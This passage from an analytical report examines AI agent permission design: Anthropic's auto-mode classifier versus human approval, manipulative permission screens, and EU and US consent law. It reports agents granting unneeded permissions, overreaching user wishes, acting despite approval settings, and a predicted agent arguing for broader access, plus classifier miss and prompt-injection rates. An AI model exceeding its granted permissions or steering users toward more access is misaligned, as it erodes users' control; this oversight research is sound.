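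To compare this with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

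The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows that testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused six of the 116 commands that it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

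Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, from about 17% of them early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others to begin with.

The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at home. A command that wipes a borrowed test machine does the tester no harm, and 82.2% of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they grant permission more readily in a controlled environment. Paid testers may also want to finish quickly. Knowing that someone was watching, however, should have made them more careful.

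The experiment gave each person one planted prompt, so it measures how often people stop a danger they have no reason to expect. It can't show which individuals are careful or how they would do over a month. The result also depends on which commands Anthropic chose. Commands close to the classifier's list of forbidden actions would favor the software, as would commands full of technical detail that people find hard to judge.

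The experiment also doesn't measure how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured this in March on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The same article reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

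Anthropic wants to remove prompts, so it had an interest in people doing badly, and it also designed the prompts they saw. The experiment compares the classifier only with Anthropic's existing prompts, at their existing frequency, and not with prompts that appear only for consequential actions or that explain in plain words what a command would delete. Either kind might do much better than 13.6%.

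Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. People who face a long run of routine prompts probably catch fewer dangerous commands than a good classifier does. But the exact figures shouldn't be applied to other agents or users, least of all to someone who gets three questions a week about their own money.

### How the default changed

Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing default, which asked before every file change and shell command, as "purposefully conservative" and safe. The March engineering article recommended auto mode mainly to people who were skipping checks altogether, and called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully.

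Less than five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. What happened next depended on what the person had done before:

- People who had never set a default saw a notice, and their sessions started in auto mode.
- Those who had set another default kept it, but could see a one-time question asking whether to switch.
- If a team's administrator had set the mode, nothing changed.
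- Large organisations kept the old default for the time being, so that their administrators could review the change.

According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the individual and team plans. Administrators of large organisations would get an email beforehand.

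In manual mode, prompts for shell commands now usually include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When Claude presents a plan, the first option for accepting it is now "Yes, and use auto mode". A mirrored copy of Anthropic's documentation from June shows that users used to get an opt-in request when they switched to auto mode, but the current version switches without confirmation.

OpenAI still makes the person the default reviewer in Codex, although Trębacz and colleagues call automatic review "a safer default".

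### The safety case and the commercial one

The best argument for the change is that a quarter of sessions previously began with no check at all. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in nine is a poor substitute for a careful reader, but it is much better than no check. The change also helps people whose rules are too broad, because auto mode sets aside rules that would allow almost any command.

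However, the new default doesn't reach all of these people. Those who had made skipping checks their default keep it unless they say yes to the one-time question. Anthropic moved people without asking only if they had never chosen a default, and most of them would have started in manual mode. The change is probably a gain for those among them who were approving every prompt without reading it, but others were reading their prompts.

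Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own modes, and may have done so to suit the task. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary one.

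In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is reassuring about the models, but it is little evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without any review.

Anthropic also has a good deal to gain from auto mode. It reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), although keener users may have adopted it first. It also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long tasks running for hours. Vorwerck (2026) calls human oversight of long or parallel sessions "the bottleneck" in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. An agent that runs for hours uses more computing, which Anthropic sells by volume to some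 customers and limits by plan for others. However, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers to Claude Code for the computing that the classifier itself uses.

Many users want fewer permission requests too. Someone who uses ChatGPT to update project notes asks for a way to approve such edits in advance in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum. They want the option to be opt-in, visible and revocable, and they want ChatGPT to still ask for confirmation before destructive actions.

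In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but objects that 11% of dangerous commands still got through and that claims this large need more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop one kind of attack he describes, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. His criticism applies equally to manual approval, because limiting what an agent can reach works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

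In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) objects to making auto mode the default, not to the mode itself. He had switched to it in June, knowing what it did and accepting the consequences, but he points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

### Is the new default manipulative?

The test is whether the design hides, distorts or burdens an option, and whether people would choose differently on a neutral screen. Neither a commercial motive nor a good safety record settles either part.

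Claude Code users can switch from auto to manual mode with one key combination. The status bar displays the current mode, and the first session in auto mode shows a notice with a link to an explanation. Making manual mode the default is harder. Anthropic tells command-line users to add a setting to a configuration file, which is a small job for a programmer but more work than keeping auto mode.

The one-time question is defensible on its own because it doesn't recur and saying no leaves the setting unchanged. The offer inside the prompts is more questionable because it returns with each ordinary shell command, when the person most wants the interruptions to stop, and saying yes affects every later action in the session. The documentation describes no similar recurring offer for people in auto mode to switch back.

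Auto mode changes who reviews Claude's actions, and it also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Someone might want only the first change, but they couldn't tell from a label about approvals that they are getting both.

The published evidence on the second part of the test is mixed. So many users had already turned off prompts that a majority might well choose auto mode on a neutral screen. But more than a fifth of the practitioners surveyed reject blanket permission. Anthropic has published no figures on what people choose when both modes are shown side by side.

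Anthropic could test how much the default affects which mode people use by showing a random sample of new users a neutral screen that accurately states what each mode tends to miss. After a month, it would compare how many of them use auto mode with how many do among new users who got the current default. About a thousand users per group would be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points if around 80% chose auto mode. A small difference would mean that the default merely saves people a click. If the difference were large, the effort required to make manual mode permanent and the repeated offers would start to matter.

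Anthropic could use its existing records to publish how many people who had deliberately chosen manual mode said yes to the one-time question, and how many of them later switched back. Outsiders would also need the question's exact wording, since a "recommended" label or a statement about safety that omits the miss rate could distort the choice.

Based on public information, the change in Claude Code looks more like an assertive default than a manipulative one. Extending it to other apps is harder to defend, because Anthropic's published comparison covers only Claude Code, where most users can read a command and can often undo a mistake. Users of the other apps may be handling mail, appointments and documents. In its guide to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic suggests staying close or considering manual approval for "money, messages sent as you, important files". An assistant like Porter spends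 much of its time on such tasks, so a fair notice of the new default would have to include that advice.

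## Where vendors could steer users toward broader permissions

Experiments with cookie banners show which designs get more people to consent, and vendors have begun to use some of these designs in agents. The table uses this evidence to forecast how permission screens will steer people. To make the forecast testable, suppose that at the end of 2027 an inspector opens new personal accounts with the ten most-used consumer agents and looks for each sign listed. The last column gives a subjective estimate of the chance that the inspector finds the sign in at least three of the ten.

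| Design | Known counterpart | Form it would take in Porter | Sign | Seen in products? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled permissions | All-or-nothing cookie consent | One button connects mail, calendar and card | The person can't grant one without the others | Partly | 85% |
| Preselected full access | Boxes ticked in advance | "Porter handles everything" is already selected | Pressing only "Continue" lets Porter send and spend without asking | No, but milder defaults are common | 15% |
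| Prominent "Always allow" | Highlighted "Accept all" | "Ask me" is in small grey type below it | The broader option is brighter, larger or quicker to choose | The option, but not the unequal styling | 60% |
| Repeated offers of more autonomy | Nagging | Approval prompts keep offering to end the questions | The offer returns after a refusal, and nothing similar offers less autonomy | Yes | 75% |
| Wording that shames caution | Refusal buttons that insult the user | "No, I like doing chores" | The label describes the person instead of the setting | No | 15% |
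| Needless loss of function | Websites that shut out people who refuse cookies | Refusing mail access disables the calendar | The feature works without the permission elsewhere, such as on another device | Not shown | 50% |
| Too many prompts | Warnings that people learn to dismiss | Porter asks before adding each label | Most prompts concern harmless actions, and the only alternative is hardly any prompts | Yes, intent unknown | 60% |
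| Hidden revocation | Subscriptions that are hard to cancel | Connecting takes two taps, disconnecting takes nine | Revoking takes more steps than granting, or access survives it | Yes | 85% |
| The agent argues for access | A salesperson | "I'd have caught that bill if I could read all your mail" | Porter requests more than the task needs and omits the narrower choice | No | 35% |

### Why some designs are likelier than others

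The estimate for hidden revocation is high partly because vendors can cause it through neglect. A good "disconnect" page takes work and brings in no money. Besides the Cowork folders, where users could not revoke access, Michael and Roesner cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found that ways of revoking permission were often deceptive or missing.

Bundling permissions has a technical cause as well as a commercial one. OAuth mostly assumes that a person approves a fixed set of permissions upfront, as Chen et al. (2026) point out in *Authorization use cases*, a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. A vendor that wants to avoid interrupting users later therefore has a reason to request every permission at the start. The closest documented case is ChatGPT's instruction to choose "Select all" for Google permissions, though some ChatGPT features may need the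 whole set.

Vendors can easily add repeated offers of more autonomy, and Claude Code's approval prompts already include one. It is less certain that vendors will make "Always allow" buttons prominent. Designers routinely highlight one main button, but the cookie experiments produced conflicting results on how much highlighting affects users' choices, so a vendor that tests it may find little reason to keep it.

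Excessive prompting is hard to interpret because a cautious engineer and a manipulative one could both build it. The alternatives a vendor offers are better evidence of intent. A vendor that wants users to stay in control can prompt them only about actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo. If users can only choose between constant prompts and almost none, the constant prompts push them toward almost none. The estimate is no higher than 60% because automatic review is already replacing prompts in several products.

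Vendors are unlikely to make full access, including spending, the default, because every unwanted purchase can lead to a complaint and a refund. There is about a 90% chance that they will choose a milder default that allows most actions and requires approval for a few.

Vendors are unlikely to shame users openly, because shaming is easy to spot and seems to work badly. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025), every participant who met a shaming message resisted it. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe et al., 2025) found that people resisted shaming more than 85% of the time. Vendors are more likely to give the cautious option a mildly unflattering name, such as "basic" or "limited".

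Outsiders would find it hardest to show that a vendor needlessly disabled a feature when a user refused a permission, because only the vendor knows what each feature requires. An inspector would need to find the same feature working without that permission.

### Two ways to set up Porter

Dana installs Porter to find train tickets in her mail and add the trips to her calendar. In the steered version, the first screen shows the message that Porter "works best with everything connected". A single large button gives Porter access to her mail, calendar, contacts and a payment card, and a grey "Not now" option closes the set-up.

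The neutral version requests mail access for this task and has a separate switch for the calendar. It leaves out payments because Dana hasn't asked Porter to buy anything. Her mail provider doesn't offer a permission limited to train tickets, so the screen states that Porter will be able to read every message.

On the next screen, Dana chooses how much Porter may do by itself. The version that steers her has "Full assistant" already selected and puts "Basic assistant" behind "More options". The neutral version shows the choices at equal size, with none selected. It also gives an example under each choice of something Porter would do without asking and a mistake that could result.

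The neutral screen also explains that "Ask me first" postpones decisions and does not by itself forbid anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* recommends making clear which decisions a rule settles now and which it leaves for later.

Porter then finds a ticket and requests permission to add the journey to Dana's calendar. The steered prompt has a bright "Always allow" button, which also covers deleting events, and a faint "Just this once" button. The neutral prompt has "Add" and "Don't add" buttons. In the neutral design, after Dana has added several journeys, Porter offers to add new entries without asking. If she declines, the offer doesn't return. Deletions still need her approval either way.

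When Dana later declines to store her card, the steered Porter stops showing ticket prices, although looking up a price doesn't require a card. The neutral Porter removes only the buy button.

A month later, the steered version of Porter displays a message every Monday that it "had to interrupt you 64 times" and offers to go hands-free. The neutral version lists the permissions it used and those it didn't, and makes removing a permission as easy as adding one.

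When Dana disconnects her mail, the steered version of Porter stops displaying messages but keeps a valid access token, which she can cancel only in her mail provider's settings. The neutral version cancels the token and confirms that access has ended.

A vendor could build most of the neutral set-up with known techniques. The August version of the IETF draft, *Authorization use cases* (2026), lists permission requests made only when access is needed, spending limits set by the user, and permissions that expire when the task ends. The draft is a proposal that vendors don't have to follow. Dana would also have to make more decisions with the neutral set-up, and if she still chooses broad autonomy, she should get it.

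### When the agent accepts the pop-up itself

Unlike a cookie dialog, an agent that operates a phone or browser can also broaden permissions itself. It may accept a permission pop-up that appears during a task so that it can finish the task. The user may never see the pop-up, so a rule about its appearance would not protect them.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested whether AI models grant unnecessary permissions on a simulated Android phone. Four models worked through 67 ordinary tasks, such as setting an alarm. At the third step of each task, a pop-up requested a permission, which was sometimes necessary for the task and sometimes not. In one unnecessary request, the clock app requested microphone access so that people could stop alarms by voice. Over 1,072 trials, GPT-5 granted 25.6% of the unnecessary requests and Gemini 3 Flash 69.2%, with the other two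 models in between. The pop-ups gave plausible reasons but used no manipulative design, so these rates are a baseline for agents that no one is trying to steer.

The models were also more likely to grant requests that seemed to come from the app they were using. During a calendar task, they granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar, but none of 32 when the same request came from a music app.

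Instructing the models to deny any permission that wasn't strictly necessary reduced unnecessary grants to at most 1.5%, but it also reduced necessary grants from 68–100% to 16–53%. If a vendor relied on this instruction alone, its agent would often fail at its work.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, tested two of the predicted designs directly. They built permission screens that offered the minimum a task needed, something broader, or a refusal. The options stayed the same while the researchers changed which one was highlighted or selected in advance. The table shows how often three models chose the minimum when the task involved one permission:

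| Model | Neutral screen | Broad option highlighted | Broad option preselected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT6-Luna | 88% | 64% | 46% | 40% |

The models completed at least 92% of the tasks under all these conditions, so someone who checked only whether the job was done would have noticed nothing. Each percentage comes from five tasks in ten layouts, so small differences between cells mean little, but the drop from the neutral screen is large for every model.

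Defaults can also steer choices toward narrower permissions. When the minimum permissions were preselected, the models chose them 96% to 100% of the time, although the oldest model then completed only 64% of the tasks.

Better checking also helps. GPT6-Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, chose correctly at least 98% of the time on the steered screens when instructed to work out the minimum permission and check its choice. With the same instructions, its accuracy was 80% on tasks that needed two permissions when the broad options were both highlighted and preselected. Having a second model judge the options from text, without seeing the screen, raised accuracy on these tasks to 100%. With the smallest model, the same method got none of those tasks right.

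### What shopping experiments add

Most other experiments test agents on shopping and media websites, where the manipulative design benefits the website rather than the agent's vendor. Their results still help predict how agents will respond to permission screens.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Manipulative designs succeeded against the agents in 55% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent and the set of tasks, compared with 31% to 33% for people. When the designs were removed from the generated websites, the agents made none of these errors. The paper also reports that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5, which was steered somewhat less often than the older GPT-4o on the generated websites (71% against 79%).

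An agent can also seem resistant to manipulative design because it is bad at completing tasks. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on four purpose-built websites. A single manipulative design succeeded 41% of the time on average, with rates for individual agents ranging from 12% to 72%. The two most susceptible agents were among the best at completing tasks, while some of the apparently resistant ones got stuck before they reached the manipulative part.

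Tang and colleagues tested six agents on 16 designs to learn why agents fail. Two models detected a ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because unticking it wasn't part of the task. Two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped at the same box to ask the user. Vendors can therefore build agents that leave such decisions to the user.

Guo and colleagues inserted manipulative designs into 55 live websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Loud designs were less effective. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that in 28 of 30 trials, three older models accepted a cookie banner that blocked the page, but they never accepted one with a loud warning that its offer was about to expire. The paper also found that no model opened the detailed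 cookie settings.

Experimental results for other designs conflict. False claims of popularity steered agents in 60% to 94% of attempts in Cuvin and colleagues' generated tasks, but all six agents resisted them in Tang and colleagues' test. Results evidently depend on how researchers build each design. The prediction that preselection would steer users is the most dependable, because preselection worked on agents in several experiments and on people in the cookie studies.

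Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist more, though the improvement may be uneven. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five agents on 45 shopping tasks with seven manipulative designs. GPT-5.1 largely withstood pop-ups and banners, but it often paid when the checkout total had risen by 20%, even with written instructions to check the total.

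A person watching the agent can help. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do some tasks alone and watch recordings of Operator doing others. People avoided the harmful default in 33% of cases when working alone and 80% when supervising. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people, and Operator's pauses to ask for input probably contributed to the higher one. Supervisors also noticed fewer manipulative designs, because they followed the agent's actions and looked less at the rest of the page.

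In the Android experiment, the permissions went to apps such as the clock. The vendor would gain more directly if Porter, while operating Dana's phone, tapped "Allow" on a pop-up requesting its own access to her contacts. This is a prediction, and no case has been documented so far. A permission log would reveal such cases if it recorded whether the person or the agent tapped the button.

### When the agent makes the case in conversation

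Porter could also ask for more access in the chat, where it can respond to Dana's specific worries and objections. This could happen even if the vendor never writes a sales pitch, because training Porter to complete as many tasks as possible may teach it that asking for broad access helps.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people might respond. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without protection, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, but warnings that also required a written response did not significantly reduce it. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

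No group received the same advice without manipulation, so the 71.7% doesn't measure manipulation's effect. People might have followed much of the advice anyway. The recommendations also concerned trips and presentations, and people may be warier of a request to read their mail. The experiment does suggest that few people would report a manipulative request, so complaints to the vendor would be a poor measure of the problem.

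Some requests in the chat will be ordinary persuasion. An inspector could test whether Porter goes further by giving it a hundred tasks that need only narrow permissions, then counting how often it asks for broader ones and how often it mentions the narrower choice. The estimate is 35% because no case has been documented and many requests would probably turn out to be reasonable.

### Subscriptions, commissions and company accounts

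A vendor paid by subscription earns the same fee whether or not Porter asks before each purchase. It gains from autonomy only if people find Porter more useful and keep paying, and each additional task adds to its computing costs. Such a vendor would probably steer people mainly toward a higher autonomy level, especially during a free trial, when they are deciding whether Porter is worth the money.

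Suppose a vendor earns a 5% commission on purchases made through Porter, and a design persuades 50,000 more people to let Porter buy without asking. If each of them spends an extra $40 a month through it, the vendor gains $100,000 a month. A vendor charging a $20 monthly subscription would gain as much only if the same design kept 5,000 customers who would otherwise have left. The figures are invented, but they show why vendors paid by commission have a stronger reason than subscription vendors to steer people toward storing cards, raising spending limits and allowing purchases without approval.

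This part of the forecast rests more on incentives than on evidence. The closest experiments are about shopping advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an assistant was steering them toward sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. In another, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product. Telling people that Porter earns a commission may therefore not protect them much by itself.

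Vendors that earn commissions should favour the broad option more on payment screens than on mail screens, and this difference should be smaller for vendors funded by subscriptions. An inspector could test this prediction by comparing the two kinds of screen within each product. If both groups of vendors show the same difference, the prediction is wrong.

Companies with administrators should see less of this steering, because an administrator can set the autonomy level for everyone and remove the repeated offers. Anthropic's decision to give large organisations more time before changing the Claude Code default fits this expectation. However, one administrator's choice can cover thousands of employees, so a vendor has more to gain from steering that person. Small firms without security staff will probably face much the same steering as consumers.

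Opening a personal account and a managed one on the same day would allow a direct comparison of their default permissions. A more permissive default on the personal account would be some evidence of steering, but not proof, because large companies also have legal reasons to want stricter settings.

### Why vendors may hold back

Wu and colleagues found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. If a vendor pushes Dana into full autonomy in the first week, an early error could make her refuse requests she would otherwise have accepted. That risk matters more to vendors that depend on long subscriptions than to those that can profit from a few quick purchases.

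Vendors have another reason for restraint, which is that a public accident could hurt them. Some already limit their agents in ways that reduce short-term use, as OpenAI did when it made Operator stop to ask for confirmation. That choice, Codex's opt-in automatic review, and the blunt label "Skip all approvals" in Claude in Chrome are evidence against the prediction that vendors will use every available means of steering users.

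The protective systems that researchers have proposed are mostly designed to stop strangers from misusing an agent, and would do little against a vendor that had obtained the user's permission through its own interface. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, all but one assumed that the agent's provider was benign, and only six clearly let people change or revoke permissions later.

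### What would prove the forecast wrong

The nine estimates add up to 4.8, so the inspector should find about five of the designs in at least three products each. Finding only one or two would suggest that the forecast overestimates how much vendors will steer people, while finding eight or nine would suggest that it underestimates this. One count can't show whether the forecast is accurate, because the designs may become more or less common together. A single large fine, for example, could persuade vendors to drop several at once. Matches with today's products don't confirm the forecast either, since those products helped shape it.

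Finding a sign also doesn't prove that the screen changes anyone's decision. Proving that requires a comparison with a neutral screen. Based on the cookie results, preselecting a broader autonomy level should raise the share of people who choose it by at least ten percentage points, provided that many people wouldn't choose it on the neutral screen. Highlighting alone should raise the share by less than five points. If highlighting matters more than preselection, the cookie experiments are a poor guide to permission screens, and regulators shouldn't use them to decide which designs to tackle first.

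## What existing law requires of permission screens, and what regulators have penalised

Regulators now act against manipulative design using rules written with cookie banners, shopping baskets and subscriptions in mind. Each rule applies only under certain conditions, such as when personal data, a payment or an online platform is involved. Whether the law applies to a permission screen therefore depends first on what the permission covers, and only then on how the screen looks.

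### Consent and cookies in the EU

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under its recitals, consent isn't free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Article 7(3) requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If a company's screen fails these conditions, the company doesn't have valid consent, even from users who clicked to agree.

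Pressing "Allow" on a permission screen isn't always consent in this sense, though. The GDPR also lets a company use data that it needs to perform a contract with the person, and Porter's vendor could argue that Porter can't find a train ticket without reading mail. That argument works for the mail, but it is weak for a contact list that the task doesn't touch, and it fails for advertising. Whatever ground the vendor relies on, Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires it to process by default only the data necessary for each purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a preselected "connect everything" option.

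The cookie rules come from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. They require consent, as the GDPR defines it, before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information already there, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. The wording isn't limited to cookies, so an agent that reads files on a laptop arguably falls under the rules, while one that fetches mail from the provider's server does not.

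France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has repeatedly fined companies under the French version of this rule. CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) concerns the banner on google.fr and youtube.com. Visitors could accept cookies with one click, but refusing took five actions. They had to click "Personalize", switch off three settings one by one and click "Confirm". Google objected that no law requires refusing to be as easy as accepting, and that the CNIL had invented the requirement in its guidelines. The CNIL answered that a choice isn't free if the screen favours "yes", and that France's highest administrative court had approved the same formula in June 2020. Google's objection has some basis in the text, because the GDPR states the equal-ease rule expressly for withdrawing consent, while regulators infer it for refusal from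 the words "freely given".

Google had put this banner up partly to satisfy an earlier order. In December 2020 the CNIL fined Google €100 million for other faults, including poor information about cookies. The CNIL accepted in April 2021 that the new banner gave enough information, but its staff had told Google in February that it would also need an "I refuse" button next to "I accept". Inspectors found no such button in June, and the CNIL fined Google another €150 million.

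The CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-024 of 31 December 2021* (2021) describes what people had to do to refuse cookies on facebook.com. They had to open "Manage data settings", scroll through a second window in which the advertising switches were already off, and press a button labelled "Accept cookies". Facebook pointed out that someone who pressed it absent-mindedly would get no advertising cookies. The CNIL replied that people who have to press "Accept cookies" to refuse them may conclude that they can't refuse. It fined Facebook €60 million.

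The CNIL's main evidence against both Google and Facebook was a count of clicks. Against Facebook, it also cited an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues on hidden refuse buttons. That study was small and didn't test Facebook's banner, but the CNIL treated it as corroboration, so a regulator probably doesn't need to test the exact screen before acting. According to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook for making it harder*, both companies had three months to make refusing as simple as accepting, or pay €100,000 per day of delay.

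Two fines from September 2025 are more directly relevant to agents. CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) deals with the screens for creating a Google account, a process much like setting up Porter. Until October 2023, refusing personalised advertising cookies took more effort than accepting them. Google then made refusing equally easy, but the CNIL still found the consent invalid because the screens didn't tell people that they had to accept some kind of advertising cookie to use Google's services. It fined Google €325 million for the cookie breach and for unrequested advertisements in Gmail, and gave it six months to fix both problems. The cookie breach affected more than 74 million accounts.

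According to CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025), a company may still lawfully make a service conditional on consent if it presents the alternatives evenly and people fully understand the consequences. Porter's vendor could probably refuse to run a mail assistant for someone who won't share mail, if it said so plainly before the person chose.

The other fine, €150 million against the clothing retailer Shein, concerned buttons that didn't work as labelled. The CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) reports that after visitors pressed "Refuse all", or withdrew their consent later, the website still placed new cookies and kept reading old ones. An inspector can find this only by checking what the website does after the click, and anyone testing an agent's "Disconnect" button would have to do the same. The CNIL issued no order, because Shein changed its website during the proceedings. Snoeck's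 *France imposes record fine of 150 million euros on Shein* (2025) reports that Shein is appealing.

### EU law beyond personal data

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act looks like the natural rule for permission screens. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their choices. The examples in the Act's recitals, listed in *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026), include practices that agent vendors could adopt, such as asking people to reconsider a choice they have already made, making cancellation harder than signing up, and setting defaults that are very difficult to change.

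But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, as a social network or a marketplace does. Porter reads one person's mail and publishes nothing. Article 25 also does not apply where the GDPR or EU law on unfair commercial practices already does. It therefore governs few permission screens, mainly those of agents that platforms build into their own services. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, cites this Act in arguing that the business that designs the set-up bears first responsibility for tainted consent. For most agents, that argument would have to rest on other laws.

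In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging the social network X €120 million, partly over a blue badge that marked accounts as "verified" although anyone could buy it. To show that the badge was deceptive, the Commission compared what it implied with what X checked. The same comparison would work for an AI agent's settings. Michael and Roesner, for example, saw Claude create email drafts without asking when the setting was "Needs approval".

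The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a wider reach because it covers any trader that deals with consumers. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. A regulator can therefore prove a breach without identifying an actual victim. Transactional decisions include buying, paying, keeping a product and exercising a contractual right, but it remains an open question whether they include choosing an autonomy level.

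An Italian case shows the risk of relying too heavily on this directive. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook €10 million for two practices. Facebook had failed to tell new users clearly that it would use their data commercially. It had also preselected the broadest exchange of data with other apps and websites, and confronted people who unticked it with the loss of features. The authority called this second practice, which closely resembles a steered permission screen, aggressive. Italian courts upheld the first finding but annulled the second.

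The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A fixed set-up screen probably doesn't count as a technique used by the AI system itself. An agent that talks its user into sharing more is more likely to be covered, but a regulator would have to prove actual or likely significant harm as well as manipulation. Losing one's savings might meet that threshold, but a few unwanted calendar entries would not.

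Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, analysed about 118 decisions from before February 2023 under the GDPR, the cookie rules and the law on unfair commercial practices. They concluded that these laws deal adequately with designs that an inspector can see or uncover, such as preselected boxes and buried ways to withdraw consent, but that manipulation built into a system's code or learned by its algorithms mostly escapes them. The collection of decisions isn't exhaustive, and the researchers used their own judgement to decide which practices counted. Still, this gap in enforcement matters more for agents than for websites, because much of what a permission means is in the agent's code. A screen can present two options fairly while hidden code determines which actions count as "low-risk".

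### Federal and state law in the US

The US has no federal statute specifically on manipulative design. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Manikandan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that the FTC rarely sues for unfairness because the standard is high and critics have accused it of stretching the concept.

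It did use unfairness against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Players could buy items with a single button, and the FTC alleged that a confusing and inconsistent layout led them to buy items by accident, for instance while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Its evidence included more than a million complaints about unwanted charges and concerns raised by Epic's employees. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds and to stop charging people without their affirmative consent. Because the unwanted charges were the injury, the FTC did not have to show how players would have behaved with a better layout. It could make a similar claim about an agent that spends money after its user has only pressed "Continue".

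The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers online subscriptions and other arrangements that treat a customer's silence as consent to further charges. Sellers must disclose the terms clearly before they take billing details, obtain express informed consent before they charge, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A company that breaks ROSCA can face civil penalties for a first offence, which it generally can't under Section 5 alone.

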